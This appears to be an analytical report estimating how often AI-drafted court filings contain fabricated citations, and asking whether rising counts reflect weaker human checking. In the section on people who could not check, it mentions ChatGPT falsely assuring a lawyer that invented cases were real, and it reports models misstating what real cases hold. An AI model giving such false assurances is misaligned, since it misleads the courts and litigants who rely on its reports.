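The 13.9% figure therefore does not describe the 2.8 million filings, or even all self-represented complaints. Because it is an average over almost three years, it cannot show how fast AI use grew. Shah and Levy flagged 5% of the complaints in their 2023 to 2025 sample, which included many filed by lawyers. The two methods differ too much for a close comparison, but one would expect this gap if self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do.

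Among freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, the flagged ones also had more legal citations for their authors to check, with a median of 6.0 per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others.

### Calibrating a detector with known hallucinations

The highest estimate comes from a study of complaints in four state courts, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026). In Santa Clara County, which includes much of Silicon Valley, the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that San Francisco's share was also above a third, and that these figures exclude debt collection cases.

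Signs of AI use rose most sharply among people without lawyers. According to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), the share of Santa Clara's self-represented complaints with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. About a third of lawyers' complaints had such signs in 2026.

Ordinary AI detectors work poorly on legal writing because it has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate. The Stanford researchers needed legal documents they could be confident were written with AI, and found them in Charlotin's database. They combined nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had flagged fake citations with a set of control documents to create a dataset called PhantomDocket. Their calibration method, ScoreMix, estimates what share of new filings resemble the flagged filings more than they resemble filings from before ChatGPT.

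A simple version of this kind of calibration, with invented numbers, works as follows. Suppose that 5% of the old filings and 85% of the known AI filings score above a certain mark. If nobody used AI in 2026, about 5% of that year's complaints should score above it, and if everybody did, about 85% should. If 37% of them do, the estimated share is:

(37 − 5) ÷ (85 − 5) = 40%

Calibration matters because an uncalibrated detector can produce almost any estimate of AI use. The researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. With the same number of recorded failures, the failure rate per AI-assisted complaint would be almost ten times higher at 10% than at 98%.

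The known AI filings are a good but imperfect reference set. In most of Charlotin's entries nobody admitted using AI, though AI is the most likely source of an invented case. The filings also come from people careless enough to get caught. A lawyer who rewrites most of an AI draft leaves fewer traces, so the method probably misses many careful users. The researchers call their estimates conservative, which is fair for the amount of AI use, but leaving careful users out of the denominator makes the failure rate look too high.

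### Recorded cases per 100,000

Stanford's figures cover a few state courts, and Santa Clara is probably not typical of the country. A better calculation is possible for the federal courts, because they have official totals and a detector estimate for each year, and Charlotin's coverage is best there.

The number of federal decisions has to be estimated. About 800 of Charlotin's 1,200 entries were American in April 2026, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), and the American share was about 68% in October. Federal courts accounted for about 68% of the American entries in June, also. Applying that federal share to Langham's American totals gives about 25 federal decisions for 2024 and 355 for 2025, close to UIC Law Library's separate count. Applying both shares to Charlotin's 1,273 decisions worldwide from the first three quarters of 2026 gives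 about 590 federal decisions, or 785 over a full year at that pace.

The upper figures in the table allow for decisions that Charlotin finds late. For example, Bloomberg Law reported that about 90% of the 712 decisions he had listed by the end of 2025 were from that year. If all the older decisions he has added since were also from 2025, the federal total for that year would be about 405. The lower figures assume that a fifth of the federal decisions came from criminal, bankruptcy or appeal cases, which are not in the civil total. Nobody appears to have published the real proportion.

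For 2024, U.S. Courts recorded 241,714 civil cases, not counting prisoners' petitions. Shah and Levy exclude the northern district of Florida because of mass filings there, which leaves about 217,000. The exclusion affects other measures even more. In the raw totals, the self-represented share falls from 22.6% in 2024 to 16.7% in 2025, the opposite of the trend they report. No official total exists yet for 2026, so the table uses an assumed range of 250,000 to 270,000 cases.

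| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, at the pace of the first nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded federal decisions | 20–35 | 285–405 | 630–865 |
| Federal civil cases, without prisoners' petitions | 217,000–242,000 | 250,000 | 250,000–270,000 |
| Complaints flagged as AI text, with sampling error | 1.7–7.0% | 7.0–15.5% | 13–24% |
| Decisions per 100,000 cases | 8–16 | 115–160 | 230–350 |
| Decisions per 100,000 AI-assisted complaints | 120–940 | 730–2,300 | 980–2,600 |

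The middle estimates for the last row, the rate per AI-assisted complaint, are about 300 for 2024, 1,350 for 2025 and 1,700 for 2026. Between 2024 and 2025 the count rose fourteenfold, but the rate rose only four to five times because three times as many complaints contained AI text. Between 2025 and 2026 the count more than doubled, while the rate rose by only about a quarter, and the ranges overlap so much that it may not have risen at all.

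Two plausible adjustments would turn that last rise into a fall. Shah and Levy's 18% is from early 2026, and if the share for the whole year is 25%, the middle estimate drops to about 1,200. Courts also rule on filings months after receiving them. Dividing each year's decisions by the previous year's AI-assisted complaints gives about 4,200 for 2025 and 3,000 for 2026. This assumes a one-year delay, which is probably too long, but the adjustments leave it unclear whether the rate has risen or fallen since 2025.

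The rate of recorded failures per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen faster than the count during 2026. Worldwide, decisions recording such failures fell by 12% to 19% between the first and third quarters, depending on the correction for late entries. If the federal courts followed that pattern while the share of AI-assisted complaints grew from 18% to 25%, their rate would have dropped by about 40%. The 25% is a guess, because the latest federal estimate is from early in the year.

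These rates use the share of AI-assisted complaints as a stand-in for AI use throughout a lawsuit, so they are not the probability that an AI-assisted complaint contains a fake case. Most fabricated citations probably appear in later briefs, which rely more on case law, and someone who wrote the complaint without AI may use a chatbot for those. A rate per AI-assisted document would be lower, perhaps much lower, because one lawsuit can contain many such documents.

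The federal totals also allow a rough comparison between lawyers and self-represented litigants. If self-represented litigants account for 60% of the federal decisions, their share of all Charlotin's American entries, they had about 510 recorded decisions per 100,000 cases in 2025. Cases without a self-represented party had about 70. Greater AI use probably explains part of this sevenfold difference. In Santa Clara, self-represented complaints showed signs of AI about twice as often as lawyers' complaints. If the gap were similar in federal court, a difference of more than three to one would remain. Weaker checking or a higher chance of being caught and recorded could explain the rest. Some of the self-represented litigants may also be prisoners, whose cases are not in the denominator, which would inflate the self-represented rate.

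### Whether the problem is rare

Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered, which is easy to defend if the comparison is with all lawsuits. At the 2026 pace, about three in every 1,000 federal civil cases lead to a recorded decision, so a judge who received 500 new civil cases a year would write one or two. Charlotin told OPB in April about a day on which ten courts had issued such decisions. For comparison, American federal courts alone receive about 1,000 new civil cases every working day.

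Charlotin's list implies about 370 state court decisions for 2026, or three per 100,000 civil cases, about a hundredth of the recorded federal rate. Some of the gap is real, because state and federal courts hear different kinds of cases. But AI drafting is common in at least two California counties, and it is hard to believe that state litigants are a hundred times less likely to file something false, so many state failures must be missing from the list.

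This supports the usual reply to Charlotin, which he also makes on his own site, that the recorded number is only a minimum. The reply is correct, but it does not show that the problem is large, because nobody has measured what fraction of failures reaches the list. If half do, about 1.7 recorded decisions per 100 AI-assisted complaints would mean 3.4 failures per 100, which suggests an occasional lapse. If only a tenth do, there would be 17 failures per 100, which would mean that people regularly file AI output without checking it.

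The count of failures is a minimum, but the true rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. Detectors miss some AI-assisted documents, which makes the measured rate too high, while unrecorded failures make it too low. If Pangram caught only half of the AI-assisted complaints and Charlotin recorded only half of the failures, the two errors would cancel out.

Charlotin is therefore probably right about the burden on courts, but his point is less informative about human oversight. For judging oversight, about one recorded decision for every 60 AI-assisted complaints is a lot, because a filer can easily look up whether a case exists. As Pfefferkorn told Focal News, using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality". The lawsuits with no recorded decision don't prove careful checking, because a person who files an AI draft unread will stay off the list if the citations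 happen to be real.

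## What pushes the count up or down

A fabrication reaches Charlotin's database only after a series of events, most of which leave no record. Someone drafts a court paper with AI, the AI output contains a fabrication, and the author fails to remove it. The opponent or the judge then notices, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin or a contributor finds the decision. A simple explanatory model, which is not a published result, multiplies the chances of these events:

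recorded cases = filings × share that use AI × chance that the AI output contains a fabrication × chance that the author misses it × chance that the court notices × chance that the judge writes about it and a compiler finds the decision

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Older AI, careful authors | Newer AI, careless authors |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Filings that use AI (18%) | 18,000 | 18,000 |
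| AI output contains a fabrication | 3,600 (20%) | 900 (5%) |
| Author misses it | 360 (10%) | 270 (30%) |
| Court notices (50%) | 180 | 135 |
| Judge writes about it (50%) | 90 | 67.5 |
| Compiler finds the decision (80%) | 72 | 54 |

The count falls by a quarter even though authors miss three times the share of fabrications. The lower count accurately reflects the burden on courts, which receive 270 false filings instead of 360, but it is misleading as a measure of checking. Because the newer AI fabricates a quarter as often, authors could miss up to 40% of its fabrications before the count rose above 72.

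In the model, human checking lowers the count when authors do it and raises the count when opponents or judges do it. If courts in the first scenario noticed 75% of the false filings instead of 50%, the count would rise from 72 to 108 without any change in how authors work.

Multiplying averages also assumes the chance of getting a fabrication is unrelated to the chance of missing it, which is probably wrong. A person using a free chatbot may get more fabrications and also have no legal database to check them against. Suppose half the authors get fabrications in 35% of their drafts and miss 18% of them, while the other half get them in 5% and miss 2%. The averages are still 20% and 10%, but the count is 115 instead of 72.

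Falling AI use probably did not cause the 2026 decline, because KQED reports that more than a third of this year's non-debt civil suits in two California counties show signs of AI. If AI use grew from 18% to 25% of filings, the other factors together must have fallen by about 40% to produce the decline in recorded decisions. The number of filings may also be growing. Liu and colleagues cite Cheng-chi Chang's argument that cheaper drafting will lead people to file more, much as more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal.

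### How often ChatGPT invents a citation

An experiment that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 provides the most direct evidence on how often AI output contains a fabrication. They collected real filings with hallucinated citations and worked backwards to write 92 prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman pay the court's fees, with an instruction to cite relevant cases. They gave the prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each was once the default for free users, so these are the models that people without lawyers were most likely to use.

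The eight models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up all of them in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. For example, ChatGPT cited a decision about grand jury subpoenas, but the volume and page it gave were those of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. The researchers did not count real cases that failed to support the argument, so the results are a minimum.

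About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The share fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, and the rise is too large to be a matter of luck. Newer models also put more citations in each document. A filing is false if even one of its citations is, so the number per document matters as much as the error rate:

chance of at least one fabrication = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of citations)

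The experiment produced about 11 citations per document on average. A document with 11 citations has a 13% chance of containing at least one error at GPT-4o's error rate and a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's. With 22 citations, the chance at GPT-5.1's rate rises to 78%. These figures assume that errors fall at random. Errors probably cluster in documents on obscure subjects, which would mean that fewer documents contain one.

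The prompts came from filings in which an AI had already made errors, so the error rates may be higher than for ordinary requests. The comparison between the eight models is fairer because they all answered the same prompts.

A possible objection is that newer models cite less famous cases, which databases are more likely to lack. Other courts had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, but the typical case chosen by one GPT-4o model only 105 times. Gaps in a database can ruin this kind of measurement. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) checked the same 400 AI answers about Ukrainian law against two versions of a database. With the version built from about 33,000 court decisions, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be invented, compared with 0.1% to 1.1% with the version built from 58 million. The ranking of the four models also changed. All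 54 citations missing from the smaller version referred to real provisions.

This is unlikely to explain the rise that Liu and colleagues found. They used Westlaw as well as the free archive, and the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and made the fewest errors.

The experiment also shows that the error rate alone does not determine the count. ChatGPT's rate in late 2025 was about a quarter of what it had been two years earlier, but Charlotin's count of American decisions rose fourteenfold from 2024 to 2025. Growing AI use and better detection must have outweighed the improvement. The experiment can't show why the count fell in 2026, because the newest of its eight models dates from late 2025. That model was almost a year old when Demir cited the study in October 2026 as evidence that the problem is not fading with newer models.

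### Tests of newer models and legal research tools

Nobody appears to have repeated the 92 prompts on the models of 2026. The closest recent test covers Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) ranked 33 models on 500 questions from court decisions. When the models could search the statute book, the 13 proprietary ones almost never cited nonexistent provisions. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download, still had fabrication rates between 11% and 24%.

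This supports the view that search has largely stopped the best models from inventing citations, but only for statutes. One database can hold every section of a country's statutes, and this one held all 106,041 of Thailand's. No free database of American case law is as complete.

The same test shows how much can go wrong even when every citation is real. The best model scored only 7.78 out of 10 under the Thai bar examiners' marking scheme. In one question, a woman died with no relatives closer than a sister, who claimed a payment from the social security fund. The law in force at the time excluded siblings, and a 2015 amendment later added them. A model that applied the current text gave the sister the money. It had cited the right section, so checking that the section existed would not have caught the error.

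Demir's multiple-choice test comes closer to measuring misrepresented sources. When the right answer was removed, text-generating models picked a wrong one on between 38% of questions (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024). The newer models generally did this less often, but 38% is still high. All six were cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do better. Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when a second model, trained to give probabilities instead of text, agreed with it. That halved the wrong citations but sent more questions to a person.

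Writers in 2026 still cite the hallucination rates of 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues measured in legal research tools. The products in that study are now more than two years old, so the figures are a poor guide to what lawyers use today. The vendors' own statements are not much better. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin reviewed their marketing and found that most had overclaimed about hallucinations and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly.

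The error rates of ordinary chatbots probably matter more for the count. People caught with AI errors had most often used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), although most decisions don't name the tool.

### What automatic checkers catch

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can find these errors. They took 1,000 passages from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written summaries of what cases had decided. On the 390 examples they kept for testing, GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were errors (its precision). For every 100 errors, it would flag about 207 passages, roughly 122 of them false alarms.

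The F1 score combines the two measures into one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 40.8 × 84.4 ÷ (40.8 + 84.4) = 55.0%

A checker can reach a high F1 score only if it does well on both precision and recall. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, had the highest F1 score at 68.8%, with a precision of 76.1% but a recall of only 62.8%. A lawyer checking a brief before filing should still prefer GPT-5, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed fake case can lead to a fine. A law clerk with fifty briefs to read might prefer fewer false alarms.

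Recall depended heavily on the type of error.

| Planted error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Name and reference from different cases | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 79% | 31% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83% | 60% | 46% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 19% | 19% |

The perfect scores for nonexistent cases are probably higher than they would be in practice, because the benchmark's made-up citations use law reports that don't exist, while a chatbot usually invents a case in a real series. Precision would also be lower in practice. About a quarter of the benchmark's citations contained an error, and in a brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

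Real briefs are also much longer than the test passages, which typically had two citations. GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per passage and ran out of steps in 29.5% of the tests. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations.

Checkers can move the count either way, down when authors run them before filing and up when opponents run them afterwards.

### Better models and pre-filing checks

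Charlotin, who has read more of these decisions than almost anyone, attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. "Hallucinations are mostly a technical issue," he told Robert. His database can't directly confirm this explanation because the decisions rarely name the tool used, and even more rarely its version.

If the fall is real, which is still uncertain, his explanation fits its size, because a 40% drop in the chance of a fabrication would be small compared with the changes between ChatGPT generations. It also fits who appears in the database. Lawyers and self-represented litigants both use chatbots, so a better chatbot should reduce entries for both groups, while sanctions and paid research tools should mainly affect lawyers.

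According to UNC Law Library, lawyers accounted for about 40% of the 1,058 American entries in early June 2026, or roughly 423. By mid-October they accounted for 587 of 1,492, so about 164 (38%) of the 434 entries Charlotin added in between involved lawyers. If lawyers alone had caused the fall in decisions between the first and third quarters, their share of the third quarter's decisions would have dropped to between 26% and 32%. This test is rough because the 40% is rounded and some of the added entries are older decisions, but it suggests that whatever reduced the count affected both lawyers and non-lawyers.

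Checking before filing could also have contributed, since some of the tools are free. CourtListener's public page looks up one citation at a time, and Hicks describes a connector that lets an AI assistant search the archive while it drafts. Nobody seems to know how many filers use either. Some filers wrongly think their citations have been checked. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes an outside lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose nonexistent authorities appeared in eight court filings. She believed that her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself, but neither was true.

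An AI assistant that looks up cases as it writes is both a better tool and a pre-filing check, so it may not be possible to tell whether the software made fewer errors or a person looked for them. The difference may not matter much for forecasting the count, but it matters a great deal for judging human oversight, because only the second explanation involves a person checking the work.

### Sanctions and court rules

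Penalties have become harder to ignore. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. An interviewee told TechNewsWorld that more than 300 federal judges now have standing orders or local rules on AI.

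Even so, well-resourced firms continue to make these mistakes. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April for a filing with fabricated citations. A month later, a Massachusetts judge refused to let a lawyer from the injury firm Morgan & Morgan appear before him. A federal court had sanctioned the lawyer in 2025 over filings that cited eight cases invented by the firm's own AI platform, and the Massachusetts judge saw no sign that the lawyer had learned from it.

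Such stories show only that sanctions don't deter everyone. A lawyer who read about *Mata* and then checked every citation doesn't appear in any database, so sanctions could deter many lawyers without the databases showing it. The timing is a stronger objection. Courts sanctioned lawyers throughout 2025 while the count rose sharply, and the judge in *HoosierVac* wrote that lesser sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct". Florida's new verification rule dates from late May 2026, and courts usually rule months after a filing, so it can have had little effect on the third quarter. The rules in Texas and the change to lawyers' duty of candour in California were still proposals when Demir wrote in October.

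Sanctions also do little to explain the fall in cases among self-represented litigants, who seldom face large fines and may never have heard of earlier cases. Lawyers' share of the new entries has held steady, whereas it would probably have dropped if sanctions had driven the fall. Sanctions and rules may have slowed the growth, but they probably did not cause much of the fall.

### Judges who write less

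The count would also fall if judges wrote fewer decisions about the same number of bad filings. Judge Debra McLaughlin told Thomson Reuters that self-represented people used to send handwritten motions with few citations, and now send polished documents that cite wrong authorities. Judges spend more time checking every citation and hold extra hearings to explain verification. Some pause a case while the litigant corrects the papers. A judge who handles a bad filing in these ways may never write a decision that a compiler could find.

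In the invented example, judges mention half of the fabrications they know of in their rulings. If that share fell to between 40% and 44%, the count would drop by 12% to 19%, and few people would notice the change. But if AI use was growing at the same time, the share would have to fall to about 30% to produce the same drop, and lawyers who follow these rulings would probably have remarked on that. Fatigue could therefore explain part of the decline, but it is less convincing as the whole explanation.

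Nobody has measured whether judges have become less likely to mention the fake cases in briefs. A researcher could take random samples of briefs from early 2025 and mid-2026, run a citation checker on both, and see how often the judge mentioned the fake cases it found. If judges let a larger share pass without comment in 2026, the count has become a worse measure of how many fake cases people file.

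### Errors that are harder to see

Another possibility is that AI-assisted filings contain as many errors as before, but of kinds that courts notice less often. The headline of Texas Lawyer's 16 November report suggested that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. The Fifth Circuit had already written in February, in an opinion that Calvert quotes, that AI errors now often take the form of invented quotations or legal rules credited to real decisions, which are harder to recognise than fake cases.

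Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 flawed filings reach the courts in one year, all with fake cases, and the courts notice 50. The next year another 100 arrive, but half contain only misrepresented holdings, of which the courts notice one in five. The courts would then notice 25 filings with fake cases and 10 with misrepresentations, so the number they catch would fall by 30%, from 50 to 35, while the number of flawed filings stayed the same. The recorded count could fall further, because judges are less likely to suspect AI when the cited case is real, and Charlotin's list excludes decisions that do not suggest AI use.

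The tests of newer models make such a shift plausible. A model that searches for real cases will invent fewer cases, but it can still misdescribe what it finds. According to Hicks, research by Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, found subtler faults in briefs by even the strongest models. The briefs sometimes conceded a point needlessly, dropped a strong argument from an earlier filing, or relied on a decision that a court had set aside. An opponent has no reason to complain about a needless concession, so that error will probably never appear in a database.

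People can also turn an obvious error into a subtle one. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. In his correction, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

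It is harder to show that these errors have become more common. Demir counted 933 matters in Charlotin's database, or 42%, in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. A year earlier, about 9% of the American entries contained no fabricated case or citation. These figures don't show an increase, because many entries, including *Mata*, contain both kinds of error.

Charlotin's spreadsheet lists the types of error for each decision, so anyone could calculate what share of each quarter's decisions involved only errors about real sources. A rising share would support the idea that subtler errors are replacing fake cases. It would not show whether better models or pre-filing checkers caused the change, since both remove invented cases first. A flat share would be harder to interpret, because courts may be missing most of the misrepresentations.

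## Does a higher count mean weaker oversight?

A growing list of fabricated citations doesn't by itself show that people check less than they used to, because the list can grow for other reasons. Some writers do treat these citations as evidence of such a decline. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026), for example, cites court filings containing material ChatGPT made up as examples of "the erosion of professional oversight". Each filing may well show a lapse, but it doesn't show that oversight has weakened over time.

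### What oversight erosion is, and what resembles it

*Oversight erosion* is a fall over time in how often or how well people check AI output they are responsible for. If errors are equally common in the passages a person checks and the ones they skip, then:

share of errors missed = 1 − (share of output checked × share of errors found when checking)

A lawyer who checks 90% of the citations in an AI draft against their sources, and catches 95% of the errors in those citations, misses 14.5% of all the errors. If she checks only 70% of the citations just as carefully, she misses 33.5%. If she still opens 90% of the cited cases but skims them and catches only 70% of the errors, she misses 37%. Both changes erode oversight, but the second would be hard to see from outside because she still seems to be checking.

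A higher count is evidence of weaker oversight only if the people, documents and errors being compared are similar. Otherwise, other changes can also raise the count, the simplest being growth in AI use. If lawyers write twice as many briefs with AI and miss the same share of the errors, twice as many briefs with errors reach the courts, although the lawyers are no less careful than before.

The mix of users can also change. Suppose lawyers miss 10% of fabrications, while self-represented litigants, many of whom have no legal database, miss 50%. If self-represented litigants grow from 20% to 40% of AI users, the overall share missed rises from 18% to 26%, even though nobody is checking less than before.

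Deceit can also look like carelessness, as when a lawyer checks the AI output, discovers that a case is fake, and cites it anyway.

To get from a rising count to a general erosion of human oversight, one needs four premises:

1. Each recorded case shows that someone failed to check.
2. More recorded cases mean more failures.
3. More failures relative to AI use mean less checking.
4. Checking in courts and ministries resembles the checking of AI elsewhere.

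### The reasons lawyers give

Lawyers' own explanations mostly confirm that someone failed to check. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (September 2025) draws on court records, found by starting from Charlotin's database, in which lawyers explained themselves or apologised. The lawyers blamed short deadlines, illness, a spouse's death, malware and an internet outage, but most often they blamed their assistants. At least seven of the 18 said that someone else had drafted the document or found the citations. One Florida lawyer, who had little experience of appeals and was handling one for free, hired a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief. He read it and filed it without looking at any of the authorities it cited.

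A few of the lawyers said they had checked, or normally did. One in Louisiana had verified her citations with Westlaw Precision, not realising that it was AI-assisted. A Michigan firm said it had made mistakes in its usual verification because its internet connection failed shortly before a midnight deadline. If these accounts are true, the lawyers tried to check but did not do it well enough.

Such accounts are hardly neutral, because the lawyers hoped to avoid punishment. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) describes a lawyer who said he had filed a working draft by mistake. The justices did not believe him and referred him for discipline.

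Rudy Renfer, the federal government lawyer in North Carolina, also blamed an unfinished draft. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), he told the court in writing that the error was "clerical in nature." He did not mention AI there or in the statement he read at the hearing, and he admitted using it only when the judge went through the false passages with him. One of them cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295.

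Renfer admitted that he had not verified the quotations, but he misled the court about how the errors arose, so his case involves both a failure to check and later deceit. The judge found that he had "knowingly" submitted fabricated quotations because he had chosen to draft with AI, had told his assistant to file the result, and should have foreseen that it might contain fabrications. This reasoning did not require him to know that the quotations were false when he filed them. Anyone who sorts recorded cases into careless and deliberate ones by the courts' wording will therefore classify some cases of unread drafts as deliberate.

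### People who could not check

A fabricated citation is harder to call a failure to check when the person who filed it had no lawyer. In *An v. Archblock*, a self-represented man asked the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) to make his opponents hand over evidence. He attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to a real decision. That decision was about a request for an arrest warrant, and the judge, Lori Will, could not find the sentence in any case, in Delaware or elsewhere. The law firm Morris James (2025) reports that the man admitted using AI but wrongly insisted that he had confirmed all his citations. The judge warned him but imposed no penalty.

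He may have believed what he said. Someone without legal training could think a citation is confirmed once they find that the case exists, or once the chatbot repeats that it is real, as ChatGPT did for Schwartz in *Mata*. Liu and colleagues cite rulings in which judges recognised that self-represented people often do not know AI can invent cases. Those who do know can search a free archive, but it has gaps, so failing to find a case there is only weak evidence that the case was invented.

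Ropes & Gray, another law firm, describes a plaintiff who told a magistrate judge that he was inexperienced in legal research and had believed his sources were accurate. The judge declined to punish him but ordered him to attach a sworn declaration to any future AI-assisted filing, confirming that the AI-generated content was accurate. He may not be able to check that content well enough to confirm this.

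An entry can safely be read as a sign of weakened oversight only if the person responsible had the means to check the material. Self-represented litigants account for about 60% of the American entries, so counting only people who had those means could remove a large part of the list, though some of these litigants could have looked up their cases for free. The excluded entries would still show a serious problem, but oversight in those cases was missing from the start rather than lost.

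### Several checks behind one entry

One recorded case can contain several failures. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a Delaware dispute, has at least two. On 22 January the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief that he had revised with AI. On 27 January the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. The lawyer filed a correction a day later that removed quotation marks but kept the false claims, and he attributed the mistake to a paralegal's review.

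The corrected brief still relied on *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who run a company almost always have financial interests aligned with the company's. That idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about someone using corporate funds for personal benefit. When the defendants pointed out the remaining errors, the lawyer insisted that his authorities supported his arguments and complained that the defendants should have talked to him before telling the court.

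Brinsa adds that the lawyer had given the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and did not recheck the citations after their review. His firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. The firm could truthfully have reported that it had a policy, trained staff and a citation check on this brief, but none of this meant that anyone had compared the brief's claims with *Perconti*. The second failure is harder to excuse than the first, because by then the lawyer knew that the AI had invented material.

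A Nevada case went much the same way. Masnick (2026), in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, quotes the ruling at length. Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, were helping a woman sue several brothels. Their local co-counsel used AI on a motion, and the opponent listed the motion's fake sources. The lawyers dismissed this as quibbling and eventually filed an amended motion, which cited a nonexistent case, *Cross*, and cited a real case for a point it does not address.

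The title of Masnick's article says that the corrected brief had "More Fake Cases", but the judge wrote that the errors "remain uncorrected". The lawyers had probably left old fabrications in place, and the judge did not say in the ruling that AI had added new ones. The six NCOSE lawyers on the case were supposed to double-check their co-counsel's citations. One of them told the judge that they had not even read the opponent's brief.

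Some checks can also fail while others succeed in the same case. *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026) describes a trademark dispute about hearing aids. A New York lawyer told a law clerk to "double confirm" the citations in a brief, then signed it without checking them herself. Her Pennsylvania co-counsel signed it without reading the case law. The judge's staff found eight citations that were false, misquoted or irrelevant. The judge waited to see whether the opponents would cite false authorities too. They did not, but they flagged only one of the brief's false quotations.

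So a clerk and two signers failed to catch the errors, the opponents caught one, and the judge's staff caught at least eight. A database would record all this as one case. It would also record a case when the author finds the errors himself, but only after filing. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, Choe-Groves decided not to penalise a patent lawyer who had himself told the court about AI errors in a brief he had already filed.

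### More failures, or more reason to report them

A higher count need not mean more failures, because courts have begun to reward lawyers for finding them in their opponents' filings. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a ruling that made the offending side pay for the time its opponent spent identifying fabricated citations. In *Support Community v. MPH International*, a California case, a defence lawyer tried to withdraw a faulty motion after the plaintiff's lawyer told him about the errors. The plaintiff's lawyer opposed the withdrawal, and in October 2025 the court awarded him fees. The dispute led to a written opinion about a mistake that could otherwise have gone unrecorded.

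Even so, the jump between 2024 and 2025 was too large for better detection alone to explain, so there were almost certainly more failures in 2025. A change as small as the fall during 2026, or a rise of the same size next year, would be much weaker evidence that the number of failures had changed.

### A bad habit that AI exposed

If failures did rise faster than AI use, people might be checking less, or AI might be making more mistakes. Liu and colleagues measured a rise in errors between the best GPT-4o model and GPT-5.1 that would by itself produce about four times as many false filings if people kept missing the same share of fabrications.

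A more troubling objection is that many lawyers may never have checked the cases they cite. A senior lawyer who signed a junior colleague's brief in 2019 without opening the cases took a small risk, because the junior had found real cases in a database. If she does the same in 2026, she could put cases invented by AI before a judge. AI would then have made failing to check more dangerous, but not more common.

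The explanations that 404 Media collected fit this reading fairly well. A Texas lawyer said he had read his law clerk's draft without thoroughly examining the cases. If their accounts are honest, he and the Florida lawyer with the freelance paralegal both relied on a colleague's work without knowing that AI was involved. To show that lawyers like these became less careful, we would need to know how often they opened the cases in their colleagues' drafts before chatbots existed, and nobody appears to have measured that.

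### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. Experiments on it can show whether AI makes people less careful, and some of the effects are large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

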